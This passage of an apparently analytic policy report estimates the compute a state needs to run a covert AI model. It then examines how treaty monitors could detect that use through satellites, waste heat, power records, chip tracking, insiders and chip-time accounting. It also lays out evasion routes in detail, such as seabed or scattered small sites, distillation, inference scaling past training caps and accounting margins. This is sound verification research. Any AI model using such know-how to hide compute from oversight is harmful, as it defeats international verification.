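The next table ranks four larger uses. The first is a hypothetical software project on which 50 agents (models that carry out a task step by step with little supervision) work in parallel for eleven days. The second is AI use by Meta's 85,000 employees, who used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to Epoch AI. If the models read 25 tokens for each one they wrote, as Epoch AI assumes, they wrote about 900,000 a second. The third is research at Anthropic, where about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*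 The last is the set of products that OpenAI offers to around a billion people.

| Use | Tokens written per second | H100e (estimate) | Megawatts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agents on one software project | 2,500 | 5–90 | 0.1 or less |
| Meta's employees | 900,000 | 1,800–33,000 | 2–36 |
| Anthropic's 30,000 research agents | up to 1.5 million | 3,000–55,000 | 3–60 |
| OpenAI's products | not estimated | about 870,000 | about 950 |

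The first three rows assume the example's model, because Meta's workers use a mix of models and Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its own. The lower number of chips in each range comes from the example's 500 tokens a second per H100e, and the higher number comes from SemiAnalysis's figure for fast output. Very long inputs could require more chips than the range shows. The table assumes that each agent writes 50 tokens a second without pausing, which is probably too high. Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If all of them came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds and may have spent much of its time waiting for other programs to finish.

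OpenAI's row is based on Epoch AI's estimate that the company used 1.74 million H100e and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, with about half going to running products. The table's power figures are based on the same estimate, which works out to about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e. Actual H100s are older than much of OpenAI's hardware and would need somewhat more power.

Anthropic's use is the most like a covert research programme, and it would take less than 5% of the 1.19 million H100e that Epoch AI attributes to the company at the end of 2025. With efficient operation, it would need about a third of the example's cluster. Only the service for a billion people is clearly too large, since it would need nearly ninety times the cluster's capacity, and a state that wants to keep a model secret is unlikely to offer it to the public. The 50 agents would need far fewer chips than the thousands that Baker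 and colleagues set as the lower limit for their methods, although a software project could well include tools for breaking into foreign networks.

### Reasoning at length

These estimates treat all tokens as equally useful, but developers can often get a better answer from the same model by using more computation on the question. They let the model write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or run many attempts and select the best. Each additional token takes another 2N operations, and a longer chain of reasoning also adds to the record that the chips must read for each new token.

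In the example, a 500-token answer takes one second of one chip's time. If the model first reasons for 50,000 tokens, the same question takes about 100 seconds. If the state runs a thousand such attempts and keeps the best, a single problem takes about 28 hours of chip time. The whole cluster could still handle around 8,600 problems a day this way.

Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in the computation per task improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in training computation. A hundredfold increase would therefore make the example's model perform like one trained with 25 times as much computation, but the cluster could work on only 1,000 tasks at once instead of 100,000. Ord notes that the gains are greatest where somebody can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and that many techniques stop helping beyond some amount of computation, though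 developers keep raising that limit. OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model.

How easily the model's use can be detected depends on what the state wants it for. A state that wants to replace a large workforce, and needs long reasoning on every task, will run out of chips and have to build more computing capacity. If it has only a few thousand hard problems, such as finding flaws in a rival's software or comparing warhead designs, the training cluster is probably enough. If inference took less computing power, the state could do more work without building, which would make detection harder.

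Heavy use of inference could also remove the need for a forbidden training run. By Ord's rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual computation per task could perform like one trained with nearly 10^27. Under a treaty that capped training at 10^25, the model would be legal, so even perfect monitoring of training would find no violation. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view among researchers that limits on training computation remain useful for a first screening but are not enough by themselves. It also notes that this much inference sometimes takes as much computation as a small training run. Monitors who watched only for training would miss this computation, although it might be the largest share of the programme's total.

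## How distillation and cheaper inference shrink the footprint

A state that needs 10,000 chips to use its covert model this year may need far fewer next year. It can train a smaller model to imitate the large one, and engineers everywhere keep reducing the computation each token requires. Longer reasoning increases the number of chips needed. Published estimates of how fast AI of a given quality gets cheaper range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, so it matters what each estimate measures.

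### Teaching a small model to imitate a large one

In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a stronger teacher. Frontier companies routinely distil their own models to offer customers cheaper versions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The work has three steps:

1. The developer collects a large number of prompts that cover what the student should be able to do.
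2. The teacher answers them, often writing out its reasoning. Where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, the developer can discard the wrong ones.
3. The student trains on the prompts and answers until it can predict the teacher's tokens well.

A developer who holds the teacher's weights can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. These carry more information than the single token the teacher generated.

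All this takes little computation compared with training the teacher. Suppose the teacher is the last section's example model, with 100 billion active parameters, and generates 100 billion tokens to train a student a tenth its size. Generating the text takes 2 × 10^22 operations and training the student takes 6 × 10^21. The total is less than a thousandth of the 3 × 10^25 operations used to train the teacher, and the 10,000-chip cluster could finish in about six hours. This assumes that the student starts as an already trained model, perhaps one that anyone can download. Training it from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would add 9 × 10^23 operations, or 3% of the teacher's total. Either way, the student needs a tenth of the computation per token, so 1,000 chips running it could generate as much text as 10,000 running the teacher.

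The student keeps much of the teacher's skill at the kinds of tasks the prompts covered, and it also learns the teacher's mistakes. It loses breadth because fewer weights leave less room for facts and for skills the prompts didn't cover.

### Making each token cheaper

Sparse models, the "mixtures of experts" of the last section, use only some of their weights for each token. Kimi K2.6 needs about a thirtieth of the operations per token that it would need if it used every weight. The chips still have to hold all of its trillion weights in memory, which limits how small a deployment can be. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found that sparse designs offered the best value among stronger open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Dense models, which use every weight, were still cheaper at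 the lowest levels of accuracy. The sparse models also tended to be newer, so other improvements may explain part of their lead.

Lower numerical precision means storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from eight bits to four halves the memory the weights take up and the time the chips spend reading them. The example's 100 gigabytes become 50, which fit on one H100 instead of two. But eight bits allow 256 values, four bits allow 16 and two bits only 4, so rounding errors grow quickly and the savings eventually run out. In 2024, the investment firm a16z was already unsure how much further the savings would go.

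Better serving software gets more tokens out of the same chips and model. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all while reading its weights only once. Paged attention allocates memory for each user's record in small blocks as the text grows, so the operator can fit more users into a batch. Both techniques use capacity that would otherwise be idle, so they can't push a chip beyond its peak speed. DeepSeek's service ran at about 8% of its chips' peak speed, so even perfect software could make it only about twelve times faster, unless the operator also lowered the precision.

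Developers can also train models to reach an answer in fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. The cost fell only threefold because OpenAI charged more per token for the newer model.

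### How fast prices have fallen

Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached a given score on each of six benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). That price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. On data from January 2024 onwards, the median was 200. These figures leave out reasoning models, which write many more tokens per answer, and they depend on tests that developers may have used in training. In its 2026 essay, Epoch AI calls them less than ideal evidence and estimates that costs fall by "very roughly" a factor of 5–10 a year.

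Gundlach and colleagues reached a similar figure by counting all the tokens a model used to complete a benchmark. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell about fivefold a year on PhD-level science questions and almost twelvefold on competition mathematics. Their estimate for software engineering is also about fivefold, but it is so uncertain that the price may not have fallen at all. In the highest band of science scores, prices fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

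*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a price index from the Oxford Internet Institute, reports a much slower fall. Zhu averaged over the benchmarked models on sale, instead of following the cheapest, and found that the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with all of the fall in 2025. Zhu found no reliable trend in the price of a completed task, which matters more here, and withdrew an earlier result. The token counts behind that calculation were measured only once, in the summer of 2026, so they couldn't show whether models became more or less wordy. Zhu also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen thirteenfold a year since 2023, but says the index has too few of the relevant models to test it.

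Du (2026) finds in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models.

| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, per token | Cheapest model at a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole benchmark at a given score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu, per token | Average price at a given capability | 1.7-fold |
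| Zhu, per task | Average price of completed work | Not established |
| Du | Token price within a market tier | 1.6- to 1.9-fold |

A state running a covert model cares about the cheapest way to do a whole task, and Gundlach and colleagues come closest to measuring how much it could save. Their data end in November 2025, and Zhu's later data suggest that the fall in prices may have slowed. In Zhu's sample, even the cheapest models with above-average capability for January 2025 fell in price by only 37% a year.

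Prices also fall for reasons unrelated to the number of chips. Competition cuts profit margins, and newer hardware does the same arithmetic for less money. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects by looking only at open-weight models, which leave sellers little room for profit, and dividing out a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs. The remaining gain was about threefold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8 on the science questions. For a footprint measured in H100e, threefold is a better guide than fivefold or tenfold.

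The owner of a covert model wouldn't get even that by waiting. Zhu found that the price of any one model falls only about 7% a year, and that nearly all the improvement came from new models that did more for a similar price. (List prices can stay the same while costs fall, so 7% probably understates how much cheaper an old model becomes to run.) To get the full gain, a state has to replace its model with a more efficient one, and distillation is a cheap way to do that. The state would also benefit from published efficiency research, unless the agreement had slowed that research too.

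### Why the best models keep getting more expensive to run

The best available performance is getting more expensive, even as any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models grew and reasoned for longer. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

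Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives some reason to think that high spending is not essential to progress. It measured how the length of tasks that models can complete has grown when their cost is capped at a fraction of what a person would charge, with caps from a quarter down to a thirty-second. Progress was just as fast under these caps. The longer tasks that models completed were not especially expensive either, although models probably succeed mainly on the long tasks that happen to be cheap.

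The number of chips a state needs therefore depends on two rates:

chips needed = chips before × growth in tokens per task ÷ gain in efficiency

Suppose a use needs 10,000 chips today. After a year at fivefold efficiency it needs 2,000. If each task also takes three times as many tokens, because the state wants better answers or harder problems solved, it needs 6,000. (The efficiency gain here covers only the cost of a token, so that shorter answers don't count twice.)

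| Gain in efficiency | Chips, same tokens per task | Chips, three times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3,300 | 10,000 |
| 5-fold | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | 3,000 |

At a threefold gain the two effects cancel out. But if the state's tasks stay the same and the threefold yearly gain continues, the number of chips it needs falls from 10,000 to 1,000 in just over two years. At about that point, the methods of Baker and colleagues stop being of much use, because they need thousands of chips to work on.

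### How much the student loses

There is little public evidence on how well distilled models do at hard, unfamiliar or long tasks. In an essay, Epoch AI judges that heavily distilled models are more brittle overall and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also suspects that below some size a model can't be a good general agent, however its developer distils it. Epoch AI gives no numbers for these claims.

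Zhu's work gives another reason to distrust a small gap in test scores. Six of the nine benchmarks Zhu could check behaved differently for models released in different years, possibly because some models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but it changed the distances between them enough to cut one estimate of the price decline by more than half. A student model that scores just below its teacher could therefore be much further behind than the scores suggest.

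Open-weight models offer an indirect comparison, since many are cheap to run. Gundlach and colleagues cite a lag of a few months to a year between open models and the frontier. Epoch AI found that the best open models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Judged by benchmarks alone, a state could wait a year and match today's frontier on a gaming computer. In the MIT data, however, proprietary models still made the fewest errors on the science questions, and the error rate of the open dense models seemed to level off at about 40%.

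A state can use both models, saving the teacher for work that the student can't do. If the teacher generates 10% of the tokens and a student a tenth its size generates the rest, the computation falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19% of the original, so the state needs 1,900 chips instead of 10,000. If the teacher generates half the tokens, the state needs 5,500. Routine programming is probably closer to the first case, while weapons research that nobody has done before probably needs the teacher for about half the tokens or more.

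### The accusations of 2026

The developer of a student model doesn't need to own the teacher model, and this became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, according to *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee eleven days earlier.

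That September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, joined in and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies allege that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that this gave them frontier models sooner and for less money.

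China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026) reports a Chinese claim that American developers had distilled Chinese models. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) relays a report of one such case, in which the American company Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model, among others, to generate early training data. Critics also point out that American developers trained on other people's work without permission.

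Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check its counts without its logs. Still, the ministry defended the practice, which suggests that the dispute is at least partly about whether such distillation is legitimate, not just whether it happened.

Distillation could weaken an agreement that caps training runs, because a state could get a strong model without a large run of its own. In the example above, training a student from scratch takes about 10^24 operations, a tenth of a cap set at 10^25. But it is unclear how much of the Chinese models' strength came from distillation. Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats* cites a Reuters report that the Trump administration believed DeepSeek had trained its next model on advanced Nvidia chips, in breach of American export controls. If so, even a company accused of heavy distillation still wanted a lot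 of advanced hardware.

The episode also shows that a developer can detect distillation from how its model is used. Anthropic could see the accounts and the exchanges because the teacher ran on its own servers. Even then, detection was slow and incomplete. The agencies date the activity to late 2024, more than a year before Anthropic published its counts. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers also buy records of other people's conversations, which the teacher's owner can hardly distinguish from normal use.

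A state that distils its own covert model doesn't use a rival's servers. It can also avoid them by distilling a teacher with open weights, which it can download once and run in private. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they came to 32 billion tokens, which the example's cluster could generate in less than two hours.

### More copies or fewer chips

Cheaper inference may not make a model harder to detect, because its owner might run more copies instead of giving up chips. Economists call this a rebound, and William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

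How far it goes depends on how strongly the owner's demand for work responds to cost, which economists call elasticity. With an elasticity of 1, the owner wants five times as much work when work gets five times cheaper. In general:

chips needed = chips before × (gain in efficiency)^(elasticity − 1)

After a fivefold efficiency gain, an owner with 10,000 chips needs 2,000 if its elasticity of demand is 0, about 4,500 if it is 0.5, and all 10,000 if it is 1. If it is 1.5, the owner wants about 22,000.

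The AI industry as a whole looks like the last of these. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, while a given level of performance has become several times cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose, because developers spent the savings on larger models and longer reasoning. Cheaper inference doesn't explain all of the growth in chip sales, though. Many of those chips train models, and customers also bought more AI because it could do new things.

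A covert owner's demand for inference should respond less to falling costs than that of a company with a billion customers, because every extra chip the covert owner buys adds to the risk of exposure. It may also have a fixed list of jobs and no use for extra answers. The rebound argument, that cheaper inference leads to more use, is strongest for a state that wants open-ended research or a large artificial workforce.

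Still, rebound is only what owners tend to do. A state that has become worried about satellites can run the old workload on 2,000 chips, which it couldn't have done a year earlier. If it keeps all 10,000 running, the site draws the same power and occupies the same building, but the model does five times as much work.

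## What outsiders can see of an undeclared computing site in operation

A state that runs a covert model at a hidden site has to power, cool, staff and repair the site for as long as it uses the model there. In principle, every month of use gives other states another chance to find the site.

If a hidden site has a 3% chance of being discovered each month, regardless of what happened in earlier months, the chance of discovery is 31% over a year, 52% over two years and 84% over five. Often, though, the months are not independent. If analysts took the site for a metalworks in March and nothing has changed, they will probably make the same mistake in April. Suppose instead that half of all hidden sites have a 6% monthly chance of discovery and the other half are hidden so well that they have none. The average chance in the first month is still 3%, but the chance over two years falls to 39%,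 and it can never exceed 50%. Sites that monitors have already missed once are more likely than others to belong to the well-hidden half.

New chances to detect a site come when something changes, such as when a technician quits, a better satellite becomes available, or an arrested smuggler explains where earlier shipments went. Repairs seem to be another source, because common ones, such as unplugging and reseating a network part, need somebody at the rack. Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026).

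A hidden site may well get fewer visits once training ends, because repairs are less urgent. A single fault can halt a whole training run, but copies of a finished model run separately, so the operator can leave a broken server switched off until somebody next visits. Microsoft left 864 servers in a sealed capsule on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1% failed. They contained no graphics chips, so AI servers might fail more often.

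### How much power the site needs

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling add to that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts (MW), or about 12 MW for 10,000. Teague and colleagues allow 150 MW for 100,000, or 15 MW for 10,000. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, so 10,000 chips need up to 12.75 MW for the servers alone. Applying Epoch AI's overhead multipliers gives 14.5 MW for all the computing equipment and 17–20 MW for the whole site at its peak.

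By Scher and Thiergart's conversion, 14 MW is what about 13,000 American homes use, but it is modest for an industrial site. An aluminium smelter can draw several hundred megawatts, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites official figures for 137 American cryptocurrency mines that average 75 MW each. It also cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low.

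The same computing power also needs less electricity every year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site had 199,000 H100e on 237 MW in September 2026 and will have 904,000 on 395 MW two years later. At those ratios, the computing equipment for 10,000 H100e would draw 12 MW in 2026 and 4.4 MW in 2028.

### Buildings and cooling seen from above

Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a public database of AI data centres. Its *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories: cooling units on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts count and measure the fans on the cooling units, then use a statistical model to estimate how much heat the units can remove and, from that, the electrical power of the computers inside. They then estimate computing capacity from the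 chips the owner probably bought.

Estimating a site's power from its visible cooling equipment can work very well. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit document. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing power draw to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it initially got an impossible 1.5 GW for a building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken one type of cooler for another. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside.

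Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power when it opened in November 2025, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A year later, Epoch AI put its coverage at 45%, with a 90% interval of 30–78%. Part of the gap is deliberate, because the database concentrates on large, recent sites. Still, these are mostly sites that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI usually starts from a news report, a company announcement or an earlier database, then fills in the details from images and permits. The owner of a covert site would try to avoid leaving any of these leads.

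The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested satellite monitoring on two known sites. In Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, the developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a satellite image from that month shows unfinished foundations. In Memphis, images of xAI's Colossus data centre led to a power estimate of 200–500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. Photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15.

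Those are useful checks on what an owner claims about a known site. But the study concludes that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding an unknown data centre or tracking its operation, because little changes outside after construction. Monitors who missed the construction have therefore missed the stage when satellites were most likely to help.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about unconcealed sites. They think satellites can find most of them down to about 10 MW, which they equate with 10,000 H100e. Below that, the cooling equipment starts to look ordinary:

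| Size of site | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW limit rests largely on one image classifier, which recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Recognising a data centre in a sample is easier than searching a country for one. If a country has a million candidate buildings and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, analysts have to check 10,000 buildings that aren't data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten also accept that if a state actively conceals its sites, nobody can rule out hidden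 ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

### Heat

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, so a thermal image can show whether a finished building is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW building in Vineland whose cooling equipment had been installed and whose reported start date was October 2025. In March 2026, SynMax judged from thermal evidence that the building was not yet operating. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, as does SatVu, which claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that it can detect when data centres go live. SatVu's newest satellite, launched in March 2026, can distinguish features 3.5 metres across.

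Waste heat is probably the best remote evidence of use at a site that analysts already suspect. A disused factory that gives off 15 MW of heat day and night needs an explanation. But heat alone does not show that a site is used for computing, since a working foundry gives off heat too.

Heat released into water is hard to detect. A river carrying 12 cubic metres a second would warm by only about 0.3°C if it absorbed 15 MW, and it would probably be narrower than one 100-metre pixel in the Landsat-8 satellite's thermal images. Teague and colleagues calculate that even 200 MW released on the seabed would be indistinguishable from natural temperature variation if the current exceeded 0.17 metres a second, as it usually does near coasts. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers, but only within about 5–20 kilometres, so they would usually have to be inside the suspect state's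 territorial waters.

Teague and colleagues consider the seabed a worse hiding place than a mine or an ordinary industrial building. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, perhaps 20–30 of them can lay the power cables an undersea site needs, and satellites can track them. The main difficulty, however, is repairing an undersea cluster during training. A state that trained its model on land and put some servers on the seabed to run it would largely avoid that problem, but it would still have to lay the cable without being seen.

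### Electricity records

A data centre appears in a utility's records as a large load that barely changes between day and night. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, but smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cold stores also run around the clock. A 10 MW load is large enough for a utility to notice, but it could come from any of these facilities. The records are most useful alongside images, for example when a warehouse that few lorries visit uses as much power as a paper mill.

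MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests that power use could help reveal undeclared sites, because states may share electricity data more readily than other intelligence and satellites can see the transmission lines that serve large sites. However, a government running a secret project can alter its utility's records before sharing them, or generate the power on site. Gas turbines have visible exhaust stacks, as the photographs of Memphis show, but a site beside an existing power station might need no new turbines. Scher and Thiergart add that the United States Navy has at least 100 reactors that each produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts, so some states already know how to power a cluster off the grid.

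### Chip purchases and shipping

Long after chips arrive, sales and shipping records may still reveal who obtained them. American export controls on China offer a test of how well this works. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's computing power for AI.

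Epoch AI estimated the computing power of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which together alleged the smuggling of about 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI lowered this figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling (it considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible), which gave 530,000 H100e. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the chips each sells in a year and added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, which gave 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI then averaged simulated results from both methods, giving more weight to the first.

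The two results are close, but both are very uncertain. Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged diversions, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. The number of dealers comes largely from an earlier model by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of 140,000 chips for 2024, close to Epoch AI's 169,000, but the two estimates share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

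Even at the low end of Epoch AI's range, the chips would fill 29 sites of 10,000 H100e each, and at the median they would fill 66. The estimate covers how many chips entered the country but doesn't identify the buildings that house them. American intelligence may know more than it publishes.

A treaty might catch more smuggling than export controls have, because the smugglers faced weak opposition. CNAS reports that they labelled shipments as tea or toys, and that the probable profits from three cases were more than twice what the responsible American agency spends on enforcing export controls in a year. A treaty with inspectors could spend far more. But dealers in China could also advertise openly, because Chinese law doesn't forbid the sales, and CNAS found 132 listings in a partial search of three online marketplaces. A secret state project wouldn't advertise, and it might not smuggle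 if it had kept back chips from before the treaty or could make its own.

Purchase records do have the advantage that they don't expire, so they can still aid detection once a model is in use. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat smuggler can expose earlier shipments. Baker and colleagues would also question suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment. An arrest in the second year of a model's use could thus lead investigators to a site that satellites had missed.

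### People and communications

An insider can reveal which model is running and for whom, which images can't show. The site may need few staff, and its guards and electricians needn't know what the computers do. The people who receive the model's work probably outnumber the staff, and they include engineers and officials who can judge its quality.

CNAS recommends rewards for people who report chip smuggling, modelled on an American programme for financial crime that has helped collect $7–22 billion in penalties since 2011. Money may matter less to somebody inside a hostile state's secret programme, who also needs a safe way out of the country. The Soviet biological weapons programme had a huge staff, yet it ran for about fifteen years before the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected.

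Network traffic reveals little about a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a training cluster's heavy traffic stays on its internal network, and that the owner can disconnect the cluster from the outside world. Using a model remotely requires a connection, but text takes little bandwidth. The cluster in the earlier example writes 5 million tokens a second, which at roughly four bytes each is 160 megabits a second. An ordinary office fibre line can carry that, and encryption would hide the content. Eavesdroppers would probably learn more from conversations about the site, such as a manager's calls to a chiller supplier.

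Sensors near a suspected site can also pick up vibration from its compressors and fans, which is particularly helpful if the site is underground. They can confirm a suspicion, but their range is too short to search a country.

### Searching for sites or tracking chips

Given these limits, Scher and Thiergart, who work at MIRI, argue that monitors should concentrate on tracking chips from the factory onwards. First, they expect that developers will be able to train one model across many sites, so that twenty sites of 5,000 chips could replace one of 100,000. Each would draw about 6 MW and look unremarkable. Second, the treaty regulates AI, and most data centres do other work. Inspecting all the medium-sized ones would mean entering hundreds or thousands of buildings, most of them without AI chips and some holding many government secrets. Third, fewer than twenty factories can make the chips.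 Scher and Thiergart would also monitor the construction of data centres.

The case for tracking chips is even stronger when the concern is a model's use rather than its training. Scher and Thiergart suppose that splitting a training run twenty ways might cost 30% more, which a state could afford. Splitting the use of a finished model would add much less to the cost because its copies hardly need to exchange data. MIRI's draft treaty would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, and satellites can't pick out a site that small.

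Baker and colleagues point out that a very scattered network needs many accomplices. If a single large site has a 50% chance of being discovered in a year, twenty small sites are more likely to all stay hidden only if each has less than a 3.4% chance of discovery, assuming the chances are independent. Small sites could well be that hard to spot by satellite, but staff and deliveries are harder to keep secret at twenty sites than at one. However, finding one small site removes only a twentieth of the state's computing power, unless records or staff there lead to the others.

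Much like Scher and Thiergart, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, finding hidden sites will become impractical before tracking new chips does. But tracking new chips can't find those that were already in private hands when the treaty began. They cite Epoch AI figures in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips have a known corporate owner, and they guess that after further work, on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for and have to be searched for.

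If a covert model was trained undetected at a hidden site, the chips there have also escaped tracking, and running the model on them creates nothing new for the tracking system to record. Tracking would help only if the owner bought more chips or an investigator re-examined an old shipment. Until then, detection would depend on people who know about the project and on searches for hidden sites, which Scher and Thiergart consider less reliable.

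## Covert use inside declared data centres and permitted work

A state can run its covert model in a declared data centre instead of at a hidden site. It can carry the weights in on a drive and use chips that are allowed to run AI. Monitors then have no new building, power line or source of heat to find. They have to work out which model the chips are running and, if the agreement restricts uses as well as models, what the work is for.

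Some proposed checks don't help detect covert use because they only separate training from inference. Plan A, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, would remove the fast network between racks of chips and limit traffic on the slower one that remains. That should slow training a great deal and inference very little. But a covert model that has finished training needs only inference, which the limits allow.

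To catch covert use in a declared data centre, monitors need a list of approved models to compare the work with. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that states could require every AI system to be on such a list before anyone runs it, even inside the organisation that built it. Developers would register each model and its training data, both during and after training, and the model might have to pass agreed safety tests. The training history matters because a model distilled from a covert one could have some of its skills. A list also creates work for lawful users. For example, a hospital that adapts an approved model to its own records changes the model's weights, so it would need approval for the adapted version too.

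### Accounting for chip time

A data centre with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours to account for every day. In one scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, the operator declares the jobs that used those hours, and monitors estimate how long each job should have taken and how much power it should have drawn. They then compare the estimates with readings from sensors near the chips. Hidden work might show up as declared jobs that run too slowly, chips that draw more power than the jobs need, or readings whose pattern doesn't match the declared jobs. The operator also has to declare non-AI jobs that run on the same chips, such as weather forecasts.

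How much this reveals depends on the margin of error. If monitors can account for chip time only to within 5%, 500 of the 10,000 chips could be doing undeclared work. At the speed in the earlier example, those chips would generate 250,000 tokens a second, enough for 5,000 parallel streams. Inference is also harder to account for than training. Chips running inference usually leave much of their capacity idle, as DeepSeek's did, so monitors can't treat spare capacity as suspicious.

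### Recording traffic at the edge

People outside the data centre have to send the model its tasks and receive its answers, so monitors can also watch the connections to the outside world. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing a device on each connection to record the traffic without showing it to the monitors.

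The device relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of digits that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The scheme has four steps:

1. The device calculates a hash for each small batch of traffic that enters or leaves.
2. It sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the foreign monitors. A simple optical splitter gives the operator a copy of the same signal, so the operator can check that no secrets are leaving with them.
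3. The operator stores the traffic itself, with a note of which job produced each batch.
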